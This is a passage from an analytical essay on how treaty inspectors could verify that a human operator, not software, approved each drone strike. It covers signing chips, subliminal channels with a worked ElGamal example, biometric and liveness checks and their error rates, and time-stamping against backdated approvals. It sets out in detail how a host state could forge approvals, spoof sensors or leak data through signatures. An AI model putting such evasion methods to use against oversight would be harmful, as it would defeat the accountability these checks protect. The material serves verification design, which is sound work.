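The inspector also has to know that the key is in such a chip. The manufacturer can build in another secret key for certifying this. The chip uses it to sign a statement that it generated the lieutenant's key internally and cannot export it, and the inspector checks the statement with the manufacturer's public key. The inspector then has to trust the manufacturer. If the state's own arsenal makes the chips, it can put the certifying key into an ordinary program and use it to sign the same statement for keys that anyone can copy.

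*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that nobody can demonstrate a human's approval remotely without a trusted device. In most uses, the person giving approval can buy one. Under a weapons treaty, the inspectors have to trust the device too, and the host state owns every other device in the room. So the treaty body would have to supply the chips, or buy a batch and pick some at random to dismantle.

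Requiring two officers' keys for each attack would help against a thief or a reckless lieutenant, but it would do little against the state, which can order both officers to use their keys.

### Simmons and the seismic stations

Sandia faced a similar lack of trust in the early 1970s, when its engineers were designing seismic stations to monitor Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union would have hosted the stations, so it might have replaced the signal of an explosion with a quiet one. Encryption would have prevented this, but the Soviets would have rejected it because they could not have checked what the American instruments were sending home.

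In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, found a compromise. The instrument would send its data unencrypted, followed by a short code computed from the whole message with a secret American key. The hosts could read the data at once, and the Americans would later give them the key so they could check that it produced exactly that code. Both sides relied on the difficulty of working out a key from a message and its code. The hosts would have to do this to forge data, and the Americans would have to do it to hide something in the code, because they would later need to reveal a key that produced it.

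The hosts still had to trust the Americans until the key arrived. Frequent changes of key could shorten that wait to roughly the delay of a two-way satellite link. Public-key cryptography, which appeared in the open literature a few years later, eliminated the wait. The instrument would encrypt its data with a secret key stored in the borehole, in a package that erased the key if anyone tampered with it. The hosts would have the matching key from the start, so they could decrypt each message and even hold it back until they had read it. Each message would also carry the station's number, the date, a clock reading and a message number, much like the fields of an operator's command.

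The remaining problem was that the Americans knew the secret key, so they could have forged a message reporting an explosion. That didn't matter if they only wanted to convince themselves. In 1962, after the Soviet Union had broken a moratorium on testing, the United States resumed its own atmospheric tests without proving anything to a third party. But to persuade the United Nations, it had to show that it could not have forged the message.

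Simmons and his colleagues considered mixing contributions from the host, the monitor and an arbiter into one key that none of them would know. They dropped the idea because the equipment would be difficult to trust in practice. Instead, each party would build its own box with its own secret key, and the data would pass through all of the boxes. The parties could use different algorithms. A forger would need every secret key, and a host could not disown a message by publishing its own key, because the other parties' keys would still protect the message.

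*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) presented a solution to that problem after nearly two decades of work. Each party had to trust only the part it had contributed, and no group could forge a message undetectably unless it included every party.

Sandia later built signing equipment. Draelos's *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* describes a module that signs both sensor data and commands. Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* reports that such hardware also worked when added to an existing monitoring system. This is encouraging for weapon consoles already in service, although adding hardware to a console that has to keep a missile strike on schedule is harder than adding it to a seismic station.

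### From the ground to the button

Simmons assumed that the data system worked and that cheating could occur only in the handling of its data. A seismometer cemented into a deep borehole comes close to meeting this assumption, because the Soviet Union could have tried to muffle an explosion but could not control the rock around the instrument. A record of an operator's command is further from meeting it, because the host state can give orders to the lieutenant who issues the command.

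The operator's console could have three signing boxes, one each from the host state, the treaty body and a neutral country. Each box would sign a message recording that someone pressed the button at 14:03:05.1 while the screen showed target 4. The state could no longer insert the command on its own that evening, and the treaty body could not fabricate a record to embarrass the state. But if the operator pressed the button because a tone sounded, as in the case of the complicit operator, the message would still be true and every signature valid, even with a fourth box.

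The boxes give inspectors some protection against a command inserted live if the button and the treaty body's box are sealed in one tamper-evident package. A program then can't press the button, though a small motor or an inattentive clerk still can. Without that seal, if the boxes receive the press as a signal from the console's software, a program can generate the signal itself.

No armed force will want a foreign signing device between its operator and its missile, because the device might fail or its maker might disable it. The device could instead monitor the command without relaying it, so that the command goes through whether or not the device works. But the weapon could then fire without the device, and a missing signature could indicate either a fault or a violation.

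### Hidden messages in signatures

The host state may also dislike a foreign signing device because its signatures might carry secrets out. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces this fear to 1978, when the United States was considering a plan that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. Simmons realized that such signatures could contain hidden messages. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify a silo, since they can represent 1,024 different values.

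The plan was to truck 100 missiles and many dummy loads between the silos, according to ScienceBlogs (2018), and the military dropped it because of the cost. One reader of that blog doubted that Simmons had remembered the treaty or even the missile correctly. The mathematical problem doesn't depend on those details.

Simmons called the hidden route a subliminal channel and explained its simplest version in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985). The sender has two secret encryption keys, and one public key decrypts the output of both. The sender uses one secret key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the message, finds exactly the agreed text and lets it through. The receiver, who knows both secret keys, checks which one the sender used.

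Many signature schemes have room for much more, because the signer picks a random number for each signature. In ElGamal's scheme, everyone knows a prime number p and a base w. The signer has a secret number u and publishes k, the remainder of w^u after division by p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random r, computes x as the remainder of w^r, and finds a y for which

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

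The signature consists of x and y. Anyone can check it by confirming that k^x · x^y and w^m leave the same remainder after division by p. An outsider cannot find r, but someone who knows u can usually solve the equation for it. A dishonest signer therefore uses the hidden message as r.

For example, if p = 23, w = 5 and the secret u is 3, then k = 10. To sign the message 14 and hide the number 9 in the signature, the signer sets r = 9 and gets x = 11 and y = 15. The host finds that 10^11 · 11^15 and 5^14 both leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, so the signature is valid. The receiver recovers the hidden number by computing (14 − 33)/15 modulo 22. In this arithmetic, 14 − 33 equals 3, and dividing by 15 is the same as multiplying by 3, so the answer is 9.

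By 1998, a signature made with the large numbers that real systems use could hide a couple of hundred bits. Forty-nine bits can identify any square meter of the earth's surface, so a signing module on a weapon console could reveal the console's position in a single signature. This method requires the receiver to know the signer's secret key, which is impossible if the key cannot leave its device. The module could still leak information slowly by trying random numbers until ten bits of x matched ten bits of the hidden message, which takes about a thousand attempts.

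Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed letting the host country intervene. The signer first locks in a random number by sending it in encrypted form. The host replies with another random number, and the signer has to use the product of the two, so neither side can choose the result. Desmedt admitted that his method for signatures was less practical than his method for authenticating messages. He also warned that a device can signal through small variations in timing, which no change to the numbers will stop.

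A scheme with only one valid signature for each message and key is simpler, because it leaves the signer nothing to choose. Having inspectors collect the signatures months later also helps, since a hidden position will probably be out of date by then. But an encryption key or a flaw in the drone's software may still be useful to an enemy, so a careful state would want more than delay.

### Key use and intent

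In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish identifying who made a request from establishing whether that party had permission for it. They want every consequential act by an AI agent to be traceable to a human, within what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. In their review of 89 sources, they found few documented systems that reliably achieve all three.

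The signature lets the drone trace the command to a key that the host state has listed under the lieutenant's name. The command's fields keep her approval of an attack on the truck from being used for an attack on a bus. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme has no counterpart to the right to contest, but one would be easy to add. The lieutenant could regularly receive a list of the attacks signed in her name. The list would expose a program that had been signing for her all summer, unless the state falsified the list or she knew about the program and kept quiet.

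The action a weapon takes can also differ from the one its operator signed for. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández separate evidence of identity, authorization and execution, and treat the gap between the approved and the executed action as an open problem. The drone in the example flies on for 2.3 seconds after the lieutenant approves the attack. If its tracker jumps to another vehicle in that time, it attacks that vehicle instead of the one she authorized. Inspectors cannot detect this from her signature, so they would have to compare the image she saw with the weapon's own video of the last seconds.

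Most work on AI agents aims to protect an organization and its staff from software that exceeds its instructions. Surapani and colleagues let the organization that deploys an agent set the agent's policies and issue its credentials. Under a weapons treaty, that organization is the host state, the party under suspicion. Even if a method stops the drone's software from using the lieutenant's key on its own, a colonel can still tell the programmers to allow it.

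An inspector can report that the lieutenant's signing key was used to approve an attack on the truck. To report that she intended the attack, the inspector also needs evidence that she had the device at the time and that the drone would not have fired if she had not pressed the button. Even with that evidence, she may have approved the attack without really considering it.

### When signatures grow old

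Altmann expects states to disclose records after about a year, but a war crimes trial may need them decades later. By then someone may have broken the signature algorithm.

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, the AI developers Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and did not mention signatures. They wrote that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Those standards specify newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. The announcement does not show that old signatures have become forgeable.

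If the weaknesses affect only the encryption that keeps data secret, signed engagement records remain as reliable as before, although an eavesdropper might be able to read copies that a state sent over a network. Weaknesses in a signature scheme used on weapon consoles would be much worse. Someone who knew how to exploit them might compute the lieutenant's secret key from her public one, then write a new command, date it to the day of the attack and sign it without touching her device. An honest state's enemies could also dismiss its genuine records as forgeries.

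The announcement date would not separate safe signatures from doubtful ones either. The weaknesses have always existed, as Anthropic and OpenAI point out, and someone else may have found them earlier and kept them secret.

Re-stamping can preserve the value of old signatures. Suppose the treaty body receives the lieutenant's signed command in 2027. It puts the command, the signature and her public key into one package, computes a new hash of the package, and signs the hash and the date under a newer algorithm. If someone breaks the old signature scheme in 2031, forgers can produce signatures that appear to date from 2027, but they can't produce the treaty body's stamp from that year. The stamp shows that her signature already existed when, as far as anyone knew, nobody could forge it. Before the newer algorithm becomes doubtful, the treaty body stamps the package again, including the earlier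 stamp.

The host state should not stamp the packages alone, since it could backdate a stamp as easily as an approval. The treaty body also has to stamp everything it holds, because it can't know which attacks will be disputed. This takes few resources because each package is small.

Old hashes are harder to renew than old signatures. The treaty body holds only the hash of the engagement record, and the host state holds the video. If the hash function is becoming weak, a new stamp on the old hash will not prevent the state from later producing a different video that matches it. Inspectors have to visit the state while the old function is still sound and have it run both the old and the new function on the original file. If the old function's result matches the hash the treaty body holds, the inspectors can take the new hash away without watching the video.

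The US National Security Agency has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them. But a glass box that accepts new algorithms must accept new software, and the host state could use the same route to install a program that signs false commands. The box should therefore accept an update only if both the host state and the treaty body have signed it. Changing the algorithm can also reopen the subliminal channel. ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, normally mixes fresh random data into each signature, so a host state that had chosen a scheme with one valid signature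 per message would have to look for hidden messages again after switching to it.

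## Tying the command to a living, identified operator

A valid signature shows that a device used the lieutenant's key. Designers usually try to connect the key to her with biometrics, which are measurements of a person's body or movements. An inspector may want them to show that a living person was at the console, that this person was the lieutenant, or that she approved this message. Each of these can be true without the others. A warm finger on a sensor shows that someone alive is there, but not who it is. A good photograph of the lieutenant may match her face with nobody in the room. If a colleague presses her finger to the sensor while she is asleep, the sensor correctly detects a living person and recognizes her, but she has approved nothing. *BioMoTouch* (2026), a paper on recognizing people by touch, calls frauds that exploit the real person's body "puppet attacks".

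### Unlocking a key for one signature

To enroll the lieutenant in a fingerprint lock, a sensor reads her finger several times, and software reduces the readings to a template, a short description of her ridge pattern. The signing chip stores this template next to her secret key. When she later touches the button, the chip scores how closely the new reading matches the template. Two readings of the same finger are never identical, so the chip has to accept any score above some threshold. Lowering the threshold means the chip rejects the lieutenant less often when her hands are wet, but it also lets in more strangers. If the score is high enough, the chip signs one message and locks the key again. Face and iris checks work the same way with a camera, which can take its reading while she watches the screen.

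The chip has to lock again after each signature, because a check at login doesn't show who issued later commands. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) describes a small indoor drone that obeys hand gestures only from an enrolled operator, but the system verifies the operator's face per session rather than per command. That is enough to keep bystanders from steering the drone, but on a weapon console, one face check in the morning would count as the operator's authorization for every command until evening, including those issued by a program.

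In *Securing a UAV Using Individual Characteristics From an EEG Signal*, Singandhupe, La and colleagues (2017) computed the encryption key for a drone's radio link from the operator's brain waves. But software can store this key and use it after the operator has left.

The engagement record can hold either the result of the check or the raw reading. A result is a short entry, such as "finger matched, score 94". It does little harm if it leaks, but inspectors have to trust the sensor and software that produced it. With the raw reading, such as the fingerprint image, they can run their own comparison a year later. They can also look for copies, because two attacks with exactly the same fingerprint image would be as suspicious as two with exactly the same button press. But if the image leaks, the lieutenant's fingerprint can't be changed. As a compromise, the chip could sign the result together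 with a hash of the raw reading and a secret random number. The state would keep the reading and show it only if inspectors disputed that attack.

### A-Tag and its error rates

In *A-Tag* (2026), Gharib, Burns and Zizi describe a system that requires a fresh sign of life before every signature. An app on a phone computes the hash of a file, such as a photograph, and sends it to the authenticator, a separate piece of software on the same phone. The authenticator triggers a one-second reading from the phone's motion sensors. If the movement looks like that of a living hand, the phone's secure chip signs the hash together with a counter. The resulting tag contains the signed data but no sensor readings. Anyone can check the tag against a register of public keys, and the register's keeper regularly publishes codes that would expose any later rewriting of the register.

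The sign of life is a kind of tremor, since muscles never hold completely still. Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026) argue in *A-Live* that machines have difficulty copying the tiny movements that a hand passes on to a phone. Their software takes one second of this motion and computes about 50 measures of it, such as its irregularity and the strength of its different frequencies. About 100 small decision trees then use these measures to classify the motion as human or not.

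The A-Tag paper gives a false-acceptance rate of 0.00015 over 61,000 attempts on Android phones, and no false acceptances in 40,000 attempts on Apple devices. The Android rate has no unit, but it must be a fraction, equal to 0.015 percent, because Gharib and colleagues list nine false acceptances in 61,000 trials in A-Live.

All three researchers work for Aerendir Mobile, the company behind the method, and they keep some details of the software secret. Their trials were also fairly easy, because the fake users were scripts operating phones in device farms, which are collections of phones that companies rent out for testing apps. In a harder test, the researchers mounted a phone on a rig with electric motors, some of them turning off-center weights, and varied the motors' number, position, speed and timing. The software rejected every attempt, but the researchers don't say how many there were.

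After zero errors in 40,000 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 13,000, at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For n = 40,000, it gives 0.000075, or about one in 13,000.

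Even that is generous, because the trials weren't fully independent. They consisted of 1,000 sessions on each of 40 models, and a flaw in one model would probably show up in many of its sessions. Applying the rule to models instead of sessions gives 3/40, so up to 7.5 percent of similar models could have a flaw that the trials missed.

A low error rate also protects less well against someone who can keep trying. At the Android rate, a phone that nobody is holding passes about once in 6,800 attempts. A-Tag allows ten requests a minute, so a program making requests continuously at that limit would get a signature after about 11 hours on average, if every attempt had the same chance of passing. A-Tag's counter goes up only when the chip signs, so the thousands of refusals would leave no trace in the tag. A weapon console should also count refusals and include the number in the signed command.

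These figures measure how often an intact sensor misclassifies a machine as a hand, so they don't apply to a state that can alter the sensor. The host state could disconnect the sensor and feed in a recording of a real hand, which would pass nearly every time. Gharib and colleagues rule this out by assuming that nobody can inject digital signals into the sensor's connection or modify the authenticator. The chip protects the key, but the authenticator enforces the rule that a sign of life has to come first. The authenticator is software, and on a weapon console the host state would write it.

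The paper also says that a tag does not establish who the person was, whether that person looked at the file, or when the chip signed it. Even a perfect tag on the command to attack the truck would show only that someone alive was holding the device.

The method would be awkward on a weapon console as well. It needs a motion sensor in something the operator holds, and a console is bolted to the floor. Gharib and colleagues suggest that a phone could provide the check for a desktop computer, but then a clerk could hold the phone while a program issued the command, so the sensor would have to be in the firing grip. Tagging a file took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, including one second to read the sensors. That would use up roughly half of the 2.3 seconds between the lieutenant's press and the shot. The software also rejected living users in 13 of 3,000 trials on Android and 8 of 2,500 on Apple devices.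 Armed forces would want an override for such cases, but any shot fired with it would have no evidence of a living operator.

### Recognizing operators by their movements

The way an operator moves the controls may identify them. This requires no extra sensor if the console already saves the control inputs. In an early study, *Continuous authentication of UAV flight command data*, software told five drone operators apart with 76 to 88 percent accuracy. *Drone Pilot Identification by Classifying Radio-Control Signals* (2018) reports about 90 percent accuracy for 20 trained pilots, although the accuracy depended on the route they flew. In *Identifying drone operator by deep learning and ensemble learning* (2021), Alkadi, Al-Ameri and colleagues added data from the drone's motion sensors and reached 97 percent among 19 pilots, but accuracy fell to 73 percent for an unknown intruder.

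The lower figure applies if the state uses a stand-in whom the inspectors have never met, because the software then has no sample of the stand-in's movements and has to detect that they are not the lieutenant's. Li, Devlen and Hou (2026), in *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, found the same weakness with computer mice. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts impostors as often as it rejects the real user. In one data set it was 5.2 percent for impostors whose movements were in the training data, and 12.7 percent when the test included impostors whose movements were not. Their best result, 0.6 percent, came from people working on their own computers, so the software may partly have recognized the computers. Operators who share one type of console would probably be harder to tell apart.

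A single button press is also a very small sample. Li and colleagues used 125 mouse events per sample and still found one sample impractical for authentication, so they combined several. Han, Zhong and Zhang (2023), in *Task-Incremental Learning for Drone Pilot Identification Scheme*, identified 15 student pilots with an average accuracy of about 95 percent, but each decision used about a minute of flight. For one pilot, accuracy was only 73.5 percent, which they attribute to the weather. Force may distinguish operators better than position does. *Beware of physiology*, a study of helicopter controls, mentions that the force on the stick varied little for any one pilot but a lot between pilots.

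An operator who searches a road and follows a truck with the cursor produces more data than a single button press does. The closest civilian equivalent may be a shooting game. In *Account Consistency from Gameplay Traces*, Zhang (2026) trained software to detect whether the same person had played two matches of Counter-Strike 2, and tested it on players who were not in the training data. Aiming and other small movements were more useful for this than players' results. In the larger data set, the software scored a pair of matches by one player higher than a pair by different players about 93 percent of the time. When it compared a match with ten earlier ones from the same account, the figure rose to 98 percent.

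Inspectors could therefore learn more from a whole shift than from one attack. The excerpt that Gubrud and Altmann would keep may last only a few seconds. If the console also sealed the control movements for the whole shift, inspectors could compare them with the lieutenant's earlier shifts and check whether someone else seemed to take over just before the attack.

Software can imitate these movements too, although *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) describes behavior as harder to fake than bodily features. In *ActReal* (2026), synthetic phone gestures got past detectors 77.5 percent of the time on average, and more than half of the attacks still succeeded when the detectors judged whole sessions. *DP-GAN* (2023) describes a program that generates realistic drone-pilot data to give identification software more examples to learn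 from. A state could use the same technique to forge such data.

A state may be able to replay recorded human movements instead of generating fake ones. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) points out that replayed human movements match human statistics by definition. Software can also adapt an old movement to a new target, so inspectors looking for replayed commands should search for near copies as well as exact ones. *BEACON* (2026), a collection of gameplay recordings for research on recognizing players, leaves resistance to imitation for future work.

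### Film of the operator's hands

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed filming the operator's hands and view of the console. A convincing forgery would have taken a lot of skilled work at the time, but in 2026 video generators can do most of it. The scene is also easy to forge, with a fixed camera, steady light, no face, no speech and only a few seconds of movement. The host state would have many hours of real footage from the same camera to imitate.

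Software that detects generated video would not help much, because the state could run the same software on its forgeries and keep only those that passed. A camera with a chip that signs the hash of each piece of film is a better safeguard, because nobody can replace the film later without getting the camera to sign again. But someone could play a generated film on a good screen in front of the lens, and the camera would sign its recording of the screen.

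The signature also fails if anyone compresses the film after signing, because that changes the file. A-Tag has an optional second hash that compares what pictures look like, and it matched more than 99 percent of photographs after common changes such as compression and resizing. But Gharib and colleagues warn that someone can alter a small part of a picture and still get a match. In an engagement record, that part could be the finger on the button, so inspectors need the exact file that the camera signed.

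Film is more useful if inspectors can compare it with other signals. A force sensor in the button should register the press at the moment the fingertip goes down in the film. The light on the lieutenant's knuckles should change when the picture on her screen changes. A program that inserts a command during an attack would have to produce film that matches all these signals before the glass box seals the record. If the state has a few hours, it can instead film a re-enactment in which the hand, the button and the screen do match.

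### False enrollment, altered sensors and willing operators

A fingerprint check compares a finger with a template, so it is only as reliable as the enrollment. The host state could enroll a sergeant's finger under the lieutenant's name, or enroll both their fingers under it. Inspectors could attend the enrollment and confirm that the template came from the woman in front of them, but they couldn't be sure of her name, because the host state also issues the identity papers. If they ask to interview the lieutenant a year later, they can use the template to check that the state has sent the same woman.

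Altered sensors are harder to rule out. A sensor that reports a match for any finger would pass a demonstration by the lieutenant, so inspectors should also try fingers that ought to fail, starting with their own. But the state could make the sensor work correctly just for the visit. *LABBA* (2026), a proposal for recognizing users by their behavior, lists another possible attack, feeding artificial data into the system. The best protection is to put the sensor in the same sealed package as the button and the treaty body's signing box.

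Better sensors don't help against a re-enactment or a complicit operator, because the lieutenant's own living finger presses the button. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, found the same gap in software that examines typing rhythm to check whether a person wrote a text. People who retyped an AI-written text passed because they really were typing, and artificial typing rhythms passed too. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, concludes that such software can confirm that a person operated the keyboard, but not that the person originated the text. Similarly, a lieutenant who presses the button when a tone sounds is carrying out the computer's decision.

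As a remedy, Condrey suggests checking whether a text's revisions make sense as a process of writing. An inspector could examine the lieutenant's use of the console in the same way. If the truck disappeared behind trees, she should have searched for it, and if the picture was unclear, she should have zoomed in. An operator who only waits for a tone may do neither. This check could expose some complicit operators and some hollow approvals, but not a careful re-enactment in which she really does search for the truck.

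### The risk to operators

If a list linking names, faces and fingerprints to attacks leaked, an enemy could use it to target operators and their families. Armed forces therefore have good reason to refuse to hand over such data, but a state with something to hide can give the same reason.

Operators' control movements can also reveal who they are. The 2018 study identified pilots from the radio signals of an ordinary transmitter, without access to the drone. Encryption makes this much harder on a military link, but an enemy with a leaked archive of control movements could work out which attacks the same person had carried out. An enemy could also search a captured weapon console for evidence of who had operated it. *Digital Forensic Research for Analyzing Drone Pilot* (Lee, Seo and Kim, 2023) examined the remote controller of a commercial drone for evidence that could help investigators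 identify the pilot.

The treaty body can do its work with less information than this. It could know the lieutenant only as operator 58, and she could cover her face at enrollment, since the inspectors only need her finger. The template would stay in her chip, and the treaty body would keep a hash of the template combined with a secret random number. If inspectors later wanted to interview operator 58, the state would give them the template and the number. They would check that the two produce the stored hash, then compare the template with the finger of the woman in front of them. They need the original template because no two readings of a finger are identical, so a hash of a new reading would never match. Anyone who stole the treaty body's files would learn how many attacks operator 58 had approved, but not who she was.

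Control movements are harder to protect in this way, because inspectors have to compare whole recordings. They could compare them at a base in the host state, on a computer both sides had examined, and take away only the scores.

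## Proving that the approval came before the shot

A fingerprint and a film can show that the lieutenant pressed the button, but not that she pressed it before the missile launched. An inspector knows only a range of possible times for each event. Let A be the latest time she could have approved the attack, and S the earliest time the drone could have fired. The inspector can be certain that the approval came before the shot only if A is earlier than S.

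The record lists the approval at 14:03:05.1 and the shot at 14:03:07.4. But the host state set both clocks, so each time could be wrong by any amount in either direction, and neither puts a limit on A or S. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme requires the console's time stamp to precede the weapon's. If the host state has tampered with the clocks in the glass boxes, this check only compares two times that the state made up.

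### Newspapers and postmarks

*Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication* (Bennett, 2003) builds a better test from two old tricks. A kidnapper photographs a hostage with today's newspaper, which proves that the photograph is no older than the newspaper. An inventor mails himself a description of his invention, and the postmark proves that the description existed by that date. Both proofs rely on a third party, the newspaper or the post office, that the person offering the proof doesn't control.

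A random beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times, can replace the newspaper. NIST runs a prototype that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds, with a signature, a time stamp and the hash of the previous value. If the lieutenant's signed command contains the value published at 14:03:00, her device signed the command after that time. The drone's own random value, 9C41, served a similar purpose, but inspectors had to trust the box that generated it.

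Like a postmark, a hash sent to an outside party shows that a file existed by a certain time. If the treaty body receives the hash of an approval file at 14:33, the inspector knows that the file was created no later than 14:33. A beacon value in the file can't show this, because it only rules out approvals signed before the value was published.

The beacon's operator could cheat by generating the numbers early and passing them to the host state. NIST belongs to the US government, which has armed drones. Bennett's remedy is to combine the numbers from several independent beacons bit by bit, so that the result is unpredictable as long as at least one operator is honest. The University of Colorado and a group called the League of Entropy also run beacons, according to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*.

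When beacons are combined, the last operator to publish can look at the other numbers and pick one that produces any result it likes. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) therefore has every beacon commit to its next random number one round in advance. The design also links the values so that checking the connection between two of them 50 years apart takes fewer than 200 steps, which would help a war crimes court decades later.

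The outsider who receives the hash could also cheat by accepting it at 14:33 and recording the time as 14:03. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* demonstrates an attack on an early time-stamping scheme in which colluding parties could backdate documents. Bennett would send each hash to several separately managed archives and rely on the majority.

### Old film with a new number

A beacon value such as 9C41 dates only the message that contains it, not the accompanying film. Bennett wanted the value to affect the scene itself, for example through a projector that throws a changing pattern on it. Old film would then show the wrong pattern. He recognized that a forger could still succeed by using a program to render a false scene, including the pattern, in real time.

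Starling Lab, a Stanford project, says it is easier to prove that something is recent than that it is old, since anyone can include the day's headlines. The forum post *Proof of posteriority* argues the opposite for video, because software may be able to draw the headline onto a blank sheet of paper in real time. The post suggests making the scene hard to simulate, for instance by filming through a tank of glittering water in which rising bubbles encode a number that dates the video.

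A lamp above the weapon console could flicker in a pattern derived from the beacon value. This would expose a simple replay of old footage, but a video generator might imitate the flicker. The lamp would not prevent a re-enactment either, because once the beacon has published the value, engineers can make the lamp repeat the 14:03 pattern at any later time.

### Half an hour for a re-enactment

Suppose that the approval in the record contains the value published at 14:03:00, and that the treaty body receives the record's hash at 14:33:00. Someone finished the record between those two times, so A, the latest time at which the approval could have been made, is 14:33:00. Even if the inspector accepts 14:03:07.4 as the time of the shot, A is almost 30 minutes too late to prove that the approval came first.

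If the drone fired on its own, the staff have 29 minutes and 52.6 seconds to stage an approval. A re-enactment now also needs the 14:03:00 value, but they can look that up, and they have time for several takes. They send the hash at 14:32, and every later check of the file succeeds. A deposit after the shot limits the time left for forgery but can't prove that the approval came first.

If the deadline is one minute after the shot, the hash has to arrive by 14:04:07.4. A minute is too short to fetch an operator from the canteen, but a state could keep a crew waiting in the next room. If the lieutenant is already at the console and approves late, at 14:03:09.0, the state still has 58.4 seconds to backdate her approval. A program that inserts commands needs only a fraction of a second. However much the treaty shortens the deadline, the test can't show that the approval came before the shot as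 long as the hash may arrive after the weapon has fired.

The console has to send out a commitment before the shot. At 14:03:05.1 it computes a hash of the signed approval, the picture on the screen and the film up to the button press, and sends it to the treaty body. The treaty body receives the hash at 14:03:05.6, 1.8 seconds before the shot. The weapon's data and the rest of the film can follow in a later deposit. If staff stage an approval that evening, the treaty body will have no matching hash from before the shot.

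Bennett's design sends hashes at frequent intervals whether or not anything is happening. Armed forces would object to sending them only before attacks, because that would warn anyone watching the line. One 32-byte hash per second comes to about 2.8 megabytes per console per day. But an approval given at 14:03:05.1 would have to wait for the next hash at 14:03:06.0, which would arrive at 14:03:06.5 and leave a margin of only 0.9 seconds. Ten hashes a second would restore most of the margin but use about 28 megabytes per console per day.

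The state also has to keep a working connection to the treaty body during a war. If the enemy cuts it, the state may have no proof that a genuine approval came before the shot. A missing commitment, like a missing identifier, therefore does not prove fraud.

### When the drone fired

The inspector also needs a value for S. A beacon value in the weapon's record can't supply it, because the drone may have fired well before someone wrote the record. A state can post-date a shot by waiting a few seconds and then writing the record with a newer beacon value. Outside observations of the launch or the explosion are better evidence.

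In Altmann's scheme, the console sends its identifier to the weapon immediately after the engagement. If it instead sent a hash of the approval along with the command, the glass box on the weapon could log the hash's arrival as, for example, event 311 and the launch as event 312. If the box was intact and detected the launch itself, these numbers would prove that the approval came first, without any clock. If the box relied on a signal from the weapon's software, the software could delay that signal until after a late approval.

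The treaty body could also return a signed receipt for each commitment, and the drone could be designed to fire only with that receipt. The shot would then have to come after the deposit, regardless of what any clock showed. But armed forces would resist this as much as they would resist a foreign signing device, and the host state could still bypass the receipt requirement.

### Clocks that drift apart

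If no single device recorded the sequence of both events, inspectors have to compare times from different clocks. An ordinary quartz clock may be wrong by 20 parts per million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. If the console's clock runs slow at that rate and the drone's runs fast, they drift apart by about 3.5 seconds a day, or 2.3 seconds in about 16 hours. If the console's clock runs fast and the drone's runs slow, a genuine record can show the drone firing before the lieutenant approved.

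A state could also exploit clock drift without forging anything. In the late approval, the lieutenant pressed the button 1.6 seconds after the shot. After about 11 hours of drift in the state's favor, the record would show her pressing it before the shot. The state could blame poor maintenance, so a treaty should set a maximum clock error and treat records from poorly maintained clocks as having no time stamp.

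Better clocks are affordable. The table uses typical errors and assumes that the two clocks drift in opposite directions.

| Type of clock | Typical error, parts per million | Separation of two clocks per day | Time until they disagree by 2.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quartz | 20 | 3.5 seconds | 16 hours |
| Quartz with temperature correction | 1 | 0.17 seconds | 13 days |
| Quartz in a small oven | 0.01 | 0.0017 seconds | 3.6 years |
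| Small atomic clock | 0.001 | 0.00017 seconds | 36 years |

If inspectors set the clocks every six months, two oven-controlled crystal clocks will differ by about 0.3 seconds by the next visit, which is accurate enough for a 2.3-second margin. But even an accurate clock can easily be set back, so each one has to be sealed in a box where the host state cannot adjust it.

### Link delay

Two devices can also compare clocks by radio. Suppose the console sends the drone a message when the console's clock reads 14:00:00.0. The drone's clock reads 14:00:00.9 when the message arrives, and the drone answers at once. The answer reaches the console when the console's clock reads 14:00:01.2, so the round trip took 1.2 seconds. If both directions took the same time, the message reached the drone at 14:00:00.6 by the console's clock, and the drone's clock is 0.3 seconds ahead.

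The outward message and the reply may not take equally long. If the outward message took no time, the drone's clock is 0.9 seconds ahead, and if it took the full 1.2 seconds, the clock is 0.3 seconds behind. An estimate that assumes equal times can therefore be off by up to half the round trip, here 0.6 seconds. A host state that runs the link can falsify the comparison by delaying messages in one direction. To shift the result by 3.9 seconds, it would have to delay them by 7.8 seconds, so inspectors should reject any comparison with a long round trip.

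Signal delay also limits which records are physically possible. A command sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, travels at least 72,000 kilometers. At the speed of light this takes 0.24 seconds, and the drone's picture takes as long to reach the operator. If a record shows that an approval was sent over such a link 0.1 seconds before the shot, either the record is false or the clocks were out of sync.

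### Satellite time and its spoofing

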